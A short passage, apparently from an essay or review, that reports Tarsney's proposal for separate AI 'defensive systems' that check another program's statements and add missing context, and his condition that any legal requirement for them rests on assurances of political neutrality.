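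Tarsney makes a similar proposal for "defensive systems", separate AI programs that check another program's statements and add notes with the context it left out. He thinks a law requiring these notes would be desirable only with very strong assurances that the defensive systems were trained in a politically neutral way. The program that writes the notes would then have to be even-handed.
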